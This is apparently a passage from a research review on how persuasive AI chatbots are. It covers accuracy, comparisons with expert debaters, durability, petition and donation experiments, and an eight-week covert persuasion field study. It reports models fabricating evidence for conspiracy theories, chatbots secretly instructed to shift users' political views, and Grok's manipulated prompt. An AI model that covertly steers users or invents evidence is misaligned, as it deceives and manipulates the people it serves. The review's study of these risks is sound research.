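Both studies found that telling chatbots to use information made them more persuasive, but this may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the information prompt from the *Science* study to four models and tested them on Americans. The prompt made no clear difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their figures aren't comparable with average ratings. The chatbots were still more persuasive than a campaign video. They raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees for state residents by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the video.

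In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version was also more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points but did not clearly increase persuasion.

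Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues favour the explanation that false claims are a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot that has to produce 25 claims for one side of an issue may use up the well-supported ones and move on to doubtful ones. Alternatively, false claims could be more persuasive than true ones, since someone who invents evidence can invent exactly what the argument needs. But when the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and it didn't become more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The Llama test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

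Even if falsehoods are a by-product, there can be many of them. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, personalisation and post-training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

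A chatbot can be accurate and persuasive if the facts support its conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory remained about as effective, at 11.0 points. The effect of arguing for one fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model, limited to true arguments, sometimes argued against the theory instead. Nine in ten of the theories were false, so the instruction mainly weakened the case for false conclusions. On a question such as how high taxes should be, both sides can make true arguments, and the same instruction might do little to help either.

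Chatbots also differ in whether they will lie when asked to. In another experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

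### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in three studies of political opinion and a fourth on donations to charity. Participants in the UK rated one of ten policy positions, then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, without learning which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. All the AI models had the information prompt.

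The researchers tried hard to give the human debaters a fair chance. They offered prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the ten positions, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The effects in the table are changes in opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
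| Tournament winners | 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each layperson, tournament winner and debater, and found that none was clearly more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

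In the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They could also see how far each conversation had moved the other person. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained more claims. Their effect on opinions rose by about 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it. The table instead compares debaters with the AI's average across all three studies.

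The researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in some conversations. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

Participants were randomly assigned to the slower AI, so this is good evidence that the AI's lead over debaters comes from how much it can write in the time available. If the lead came from greater insight into people or better phrasing, the AI should have kept at least part of it in short messages. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI mostly lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much.

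The slower AI still matched people who had spent years winning debates and had just had eight hours of coaching, and it did about twice as well as ordinary people had in the first study. Speed and length explain why AI beats the best debaters, but not why it can match them without either advantage.

Speed and length probably help largely because they allow more claims. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slower one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each additional claim adds less. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI.

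The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, however. Judging by the researchers' figures, coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or explained them better. The limits on the AI also made its messages both shorter and slower, so we can't tell which change hurt its performance more.

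The experiment also favored AI more than some real settings would. All the conversations took place in writing, and human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Nobody in these studies had the advantages of a pupil's own teacher, who can speak to the pupil face to face and may already have her trust.

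### How long the changes lasted

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned participants from their first experiment again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a change of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the *Nature* study, found that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

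Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they surveyed 2,782 participants from their three studies of opinion, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants who had talked to an AI were about as likely to answer it as those who had talked to a human.

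Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. In the *Science* study, people lost about 60% of the change in one month. If they had kept losing 60% of what remained every month, only about one part in ten thousand (0.4¹⁰) would have been left after ten months. The other study's figure of 14% is far higher, so a small part of the change may be fairly lasting, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and participants.

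Costello, Pennycook and Rand, by contrast, reported that belief in conspiracy theories fell and had not rebounded after two months. In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September the authors released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and again found a reduction of about 20% that was still present after two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The immediate effect therefore looks solid, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker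 because it comes from participants who returned for the follow-ups.

If the difference in durability is real, it may be because a political opinion is more likely to be challenged after the conversation than a factual explanation is. Someone who believes the moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave can learn why a flag moves like that in a vacuum, and is unlikely to come across a new reason to doubt the explanation the following week. But when someone's view on immigration has moved by 9 points, she goes back to the same friends, newspapers and party loyalties, and will soon hear the arguments for her old opinion again.

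The conspiracy conversations also addressed each believer's own evidence. In the *Science* study, a profile of the participant made little difference, but knowing someone's age and party doesn't reveal which piece of evidence convinced her. If the chatbot refutes that piece, she may have no reason left to hold the belief.

The accuracy of the claims may matter too. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the chatbot's claims in the 2024 experiment as true. A participant who looked them up later would usually have found them correct, while participants in the political studies were more likely to discover that the chatbot had misled them. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. That would require the same chatbot to discuss both kinds of topic with similar people, with the same follow-up period for each.

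Follow-ups to the later conspiracy trials don't show whether people keep a changed belief, because Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about different events. They tested whether scepticism spreads to new cases, which is more demanding. Two months after the Trump experiment, another gunman was found on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about it, though belief in conspiracies in general was about 3 points lower.

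### Informing people and overwhelming them

Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. A participant may give a higher rating on a scale from 0 to 100 because she is better informed or because she gave in when she couldn't answer every claim, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations of why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer series of claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. In both cases, the chatbot would seem to be informing people. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without judging any of them, and then a chatbot could persuade them with quantity alone. The data can't show which explanation is right.

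Some of the findings suggest that persuaders overwhelmed participants. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot is also poor evidence of learning, because inaccurate claims were as closely associated with it as accurate ones. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people even rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it.

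True claims can also mislead. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it could still slightly increase people's belief in conspiracy theories by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would have found little to object to. To judge whether a chatbot has informed someone, we also need to know what it left out.

Other findings suggest that people respond to what a chatbot tells them as well as to how much. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), chatbots discussed claims of fraud in the 2020 election with Republicans who believed those claims. The conversations reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. In the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings, the chatbot also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. Hardly anything was known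 about the gunman who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the chatbot used less evidence and more often pointed out how little anyone knew, or asked what would change the person's mind. Belief still fell by 7 points, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need many facts to change someone's mind.

The September 2026 follow-up is also weak evidence against the idea that the AI merely wore people down. Psychologists generally expect opinions to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, but the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did, even though its messages were much longer and quicker. The evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained.

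A better test would separate the number of claims from the time people have to consider them. Researchers could give two groups the same 12 claims, including a few false ones. One group would get five minutes, and the other an hour and a search engine. A week later, researchers could ask participants which claims they remembered, which they had checked and what the best argument on the other side was. If the claims work by informing people, the slower group should be persuaded at least as much by the true claims and less by the false ones.

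An AI tutor could send a pupil who hates mathematics 37 reasons to like it in a quarter of an hour, and her agreement with "I enjoy doing mathematics" might well rise before she had thought about any of them. Or it could give her the birthday puzzle and time to work it out.

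## From opinion to action: petitions and donations

Most studies of political persuasion only ask participants to rate their opinions, and moving a rating from 50 to 60 takes no effort or money. But a campaign needs people to sign, donate or vote, and a school that wants pupils to love mathematics also wants them to do mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them.

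### Signing real petitions

The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. About four in five then exchanged text messages, typically for about seven minutes, with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

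Afterwards, everyone could sign. To sign, they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment kept two of the first one's five models, added two newer ones, and used two different petitions and new persuasion strategies. Both experiments included a prompt that told the chatbot to give facts about the issue, and the effect of that prompt rose from about 12 points to 16, so the new strategies can't explain the whole increase.

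In the first experiment, participants could also help the organisation in other ways.

| What participants could do | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Sign the petition | 12.8 points more likely |
| Leave money raised in the study with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 points more likely |
| Give away some of a bonus of between 50p and £4 | 4.9% more of the bonus, or about 8p |
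| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p per click | 2.3 more clicks |

The effects were smallest where participants had to give up their own money or do something tedious. The result for clicking was also no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

The control group read about the petition and rated it but did not discuss it. Some of the extra signatures may therefore have come from spending seven minutes on the subject rather than from the chatbot's arguments. A third group, with a chatbot that described the petition neutrally, would have shown how much the persuasion added.

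### Why attitudes and actions came apart

The conversations also made people more favourable to the petitions, by 0.15 SD in the second experiment. But a chatbot's effect on attitudes had little relation to its effect on signing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared the two effects across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and eight strategies in the second. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

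These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual participants. A participant who came to like a petition more may well have been more likely to sign it.

The correlations are also very imprecise. With only 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, and with eight strategies the range is about −0.6 to +0.8. Each version in the first experiment talked to only about 430 people, so its measured effect on signing could easily be several points off, and such random error pulls a correlation towards zero. The lack of a clear correlation is therefore weak evidence that no relationship exists. It is better evidence against a very close relationship, because across the same 15 versions, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with how much their attitudes improved. How much they said they had learned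 had no clear relationship with signing.

The results for the information prompt are more convincing because they come from a direct comparison between large, randomly assigned groups. In the first experiment, giving facts about the issue improved attitudes by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a mixture of other prompts, but did not bring in more signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for signing, at 16.2 points.

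Voters can also learn from a chatbot without acting differently. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions, but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or which side they took. It wasn't trying to persuade anyone, so the result shows only that better information didn't change behaviour by itself.

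The gap probably arose because the petition chatbots changed the attitudes of some people and the behaviour of others. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that attitudes improved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A longtime opponent of facial recognition won't learn much from more arguments against it, but may never have got round to signing a petition. After seven minutes with the chatbot, someone who rather likes the technology may begin to doubt it and still not want to sign.

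This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The researchers' checks suggested that the pattern wasn't due to supporters starting too close to the top of the rating scale to move up.

If the same is true of mathematics, a tutor could get pupils to do many more extra problems without winning over anyone who dislikes the subject. All the extra work might come from pupils who already liked mathematics and needed only a push. To find out, a school would have to look separately at the pupils who hated it at the start.

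### How the chatbots prompted action

The eight strategies in the second experiment came from earlier research on persuasion. One gave information about the issue, and another explained what one person's signature or donation achieves. A third used vivid descriptions of suffering or injustice to arouse emotion.

The other strategies aimed more directly at getting people to act. With implementation intentions, the chatbot helped the person plan when, where and how she would act. With commitment escalation, it started with a value she readily agreed with, then asked her to state what she intended to do, and then asked for a promise, so that refusing to sign would feel inconsistent. With anticipated regret, it asked her to imagine how she would feel later if she had done nothing. With identity labelling, it described her as the sort of person who acts on her values. In the last condition, the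 chatbot received descriptions of all seven strategies and could use any of them.

This mixture worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. But with about 1,000 people per strategy, the gap between the mixture and planning could be due to chance. Even the worst strategy had about two-thirds of the effect of the best, which suggests that much of the effect came from having a conversation about a cause that ended with a request, as all the strategies did.

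Some of these strategies can help people do what they already want to do. A pupil who wants to do more mathematics may find it useful to decide to try one puzzle after breakfast on Saturdays. But commitment escalation can also lead her to promise something she would have refused if the chatbot had asked for it at the start.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using chatbots this way is getting people to have the conversation. They paid their participants, and a campaign might find that most people decline to chat. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use.

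### Raising money for charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who compared AI with debaters and canvassers on political opinions, also ran an experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation, typically ten minutes long, with one of these canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to focus on what individual donations achieve.

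Compared with a control group that had talked about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the total donated was not, because people in the control group also donated. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven individual strategies from the petition study. The gap was largest for helping them make plans, which the AI's instructions gave no special emphasis. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they aren't a reliable guide to what changed people's behaviour.

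The stakes were also low. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account.

### When acting costs more

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China with 2,671 parents of girls in middle school. HPV is the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. The decision was a more expensive one, because these parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 a dose. Parents in 90 randomly chosen school classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, while parents in 90 other classes got only the usual local health information.

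By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Yet the chatbot had no clear effect on how willing parents said they were to vaccinate, or on their confidence in the vaccine. About three-quarters of the parents were already willing at the start. As with the petitions, the chatbot probably got people to act on a view they already held.

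Most of these outcomes were appointments that parents reported themselves. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group had received a vaccine, compared with one in the other group. Parents in the chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, and the reminders alone might have led to some of the bookings. Even so, this is useful evidence that a chatbot can affect a decision that takes more effort than typing a name.

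In other experiments, a change in belief did not reliably lead to action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro with printed-style cards that argued for the same side, using 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot argued for a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the researchers then offered participants two ways to act on their opinion.

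| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Act that cost no money | Act that put a bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more | More people willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Investment | Changed more | No clear difference in requests for a financial adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Health supplements | Mixed results | No clear difference in requests for a health adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial |

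The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, though participants didn't know this until afterwards. Gemini had instructions to change an opinion, while the petition chatbots had instructions to ask for a particular act. The results suggest that changing people's opinions doesn't reliably get them to act.

A chatbot can also redirect a choice without making people value what they chose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose a free e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those who used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search engine. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, only about a third of participants kept the book, and the share didn't clearly differ between the groups. People who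 had used a chatbot enjoyed choosing more, but were no more likely to say they would read the book.

A chatbot might similarly get a pupil to choose a book of number puzzles when she has to take something home from the library. To find out whether the chatbot had made her more interested in mathematics, the school would need to know whether she opened the book.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p (interval −2.2p to +5.0p), so at least about two-thirds of the original lead had disappeared. A small lasting effect is still possible.

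In *Whale You Go Green?*, published in October 2026, 576 American participants talked about the environment with a text chatbot or one of four speaking avatars, including a beluga whale, or had no conversation. They then chose between products with more or less packaging in a simulated shop. All four avatars immediately increased the number of greener choices, by 0.4 to 0.6 out of four, but the text chatbot had no effect. Neither the avatars nor the chatbot raised the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause.

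Two months later, only the whale group still chose clearly more green products than the group that had no conversation, about 0.66 more out of four. But half the participants hadn't returned, and some of those who did had talked to their avatar again, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. In direct comparisons, the whale had no clear advantage over the other avatars. Participants also didn't buy any of the products they chose. Even returning participants who had never had a conversation chose more green products than at the start, an average of 2.71 instead of 1.98. Repeating the task may have taught them what the researchers were looking for.

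An action can have lasting consequences even if the feeling behind it fades. Save the Children can use a donation whether or not the donor would give again, and people who signed a petition had agreed to receive emails that might contain further requests. Likewise, a chatbot might persuade a pupil to join a mathematics club, and she might lose her enthusiasm within days. If she goes anyway, the people and problems there could give her a new reason to return.

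## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

Operators can rewrite a system prompt overnight, so a company could try to steer millions of users at once. A clumsy example came on 14 May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised more checks. The Decoder (2025)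 notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

People noticed within hours because genocide is unrelated to baseball. A company that wanted to change opinions unnoticed would insert its message only into conversations where it fitted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this works in a field experiment (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

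### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a chatbot service much like commercial ones, with web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants spent about four weeks just getting used to the service, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks they paid each person $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

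| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the user's view of universal basic income | A non-political topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Normal | The chatbot argued directly against the user's view of universal basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Normal | A non-political topic |

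Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have a firm opinion about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for those subjects, explain UBI briefly and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the remark fitted. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might have read a short aside about UBI among the advice. A second AI model checked whether these additions seemed forced, and the service deleted any closing paragraph that failed the check.

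### What the covert and open persuasion achieved

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot had argued, or about 0.05 of a step on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a step. The researchers also treated one question, about a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

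The effect of covert persuasion may be zero. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD, and the effect counts as statistically significant because Velez and colleagues had preregistered a test for movement in one direction only. The interval for the change in votes, −1.6 to +3.7 points, includes zero. The researchers also asked one question about UBI in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, and found no clear effect in any survey and no sign of one building.

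The chatbot's underlying models can change opinions, so a lack of persuasive ability doesn't explain the result. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In a separate survey experiment, a single open conversation with these models moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, respectively.

Some of the tenfold gap is due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but people in the covert group might have read their last sentence about UBI weeks before they were surveyed. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that would have measured this, but cancelled it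 because the covert effect was so small.

### How seldom the chatbot got the chance

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share to 60%, which would otherwise have taken about 11 more weeks. The other 40% never saw UBI mentioned. Overall, the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

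The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on most political subjects. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that persuasion requires. A person has to receive a message and then accept it. For an experiment like this one, the first step gives a simple formula:

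average effect = share of people who received the message × average effect on those people

The covert effect was 0.034 SD across all participants, and 60% of them came across UBI, which gives about 0.06 SD per exposed person (0.034 / 0.60). This assumes that the hidden instruction had no influence on the other 40%, for instance by changing the chatbot's other remarks about the economy. The estimate also treats someone who saw one mention of UBI the same as someone who saw ten. And it applies only to people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI, who may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

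Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counted people as reached only if they had received the intended argument, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly arguing its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people reached by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (interval 0 to 0.136).

Low exposure explains only part of why the covert remarks had so little effect. They reached about half the group, so if they had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been roughly 0.18 SD. The actual effect was a fifth of that. The open conversation's effect was therefore about ten times as large, with a factor of two due to exposure and a factor of five due to the covert remarks' weaker effect on the people who read them.

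The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Many readers had probably forgotten them by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the effect per person reached was 0.14 SD. Forgetting may therefore explain a good part of the gap, but these people weren't a random sample, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as causal.

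More exposure didn't clearly help either. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many chances each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the uncertainty is about as large as the whole covert effect, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from repetition.

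### When people were already on the subject

A smaller test on the same service had a different result. In July, before the UBI experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. For the others, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. By the final survey, nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instruction, the effect had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

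The slant mainly affected people's beliefs about harm. Eight weeks later, they were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The researchers hadn't preregistered this test, but it involved thousands of randomly assigned people, so the result deserves to be taken seriously.

This persuasion was covert too, since the chatbot was instructed never to disclose its aim, but it didn't need a pretext to raise the subject. A company that wants to influence its users might be more effective if it slants the answers to questions they already ask than if it slips remarks into other conversations.

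A mathematics tutor is in the same position. Pupils open it to do mathematics, so an instruction to make them love the subject could influence every session. Such a tutor may have other limits, but it won't lack opportunities to persuade.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy, because they guarantee a conversation that would otherwise rarely happen. The researchers who ran the petition experiments had already suspected that getting people to talk to the chatbot would be the hard part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small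 to transform campaigning.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters. The campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied, or two or three of every thousand voters targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

People seldom discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. But a small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has 20 conversations a week has about a thousand a year, and at a rate of 0.5%, about five of those would concern elections. In the UBI experiment, mentions in 3.4% of conversations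 reached 60% of the group.

The effect on UBI could be larger or smaller than the effect on other issues. Velez and colleagues reasonably expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions. But few people ask a chatbot about UBI, whereas some will ask about the candidates before an election, and then the chatbot doesn't need to wait for a chance to bring up the subject.

The instruction was also deliberately restrained, allowing at most one mention per conversation. A company could have its chatbot argue more often and at greater length, though users might notice. Even with this limit, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were only about an eighth of a step on a five-point scale, however, and the covert group trusted the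 chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Participants had also agreed beforehand to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice less.

Paying people to have ten conversations a week probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would get with unpaid users. But someone chatting to earn $4 may not read the answers very carefully.

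Even a small effect could matter if many people use the same chatbot. If ten million people vote on a ballot measure and half of them use one chatbot, changing the votes of 1% of its users would change 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close result. A company that wanted a particular outcome would gain nothing from users who already agreed with it. The experiment's results don't establish an influence of that size, but they don't rule it out either.

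Election results wouldn't settle the question. Tadepalli points out that Republican groups paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is some evidence against a large effect of AI advertising, but polling errors of that size would hide a covert change of one point.

I think the researchers' conclusion is right about remarks slipped into unrelated conversations, but their social media test shows why it may not apply to slanted answers. A separate question is whether a company wrongs its users by trying to influence them covertly, even if it has little effect.

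Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a company's chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. This should work well if the chatbot gives everyone the same slant. It would be harder with an instruction like the one in the experiment, which depended on each user's existing opinion, because the outsiders would have to pose as users with different views.

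### Repeated open conversations

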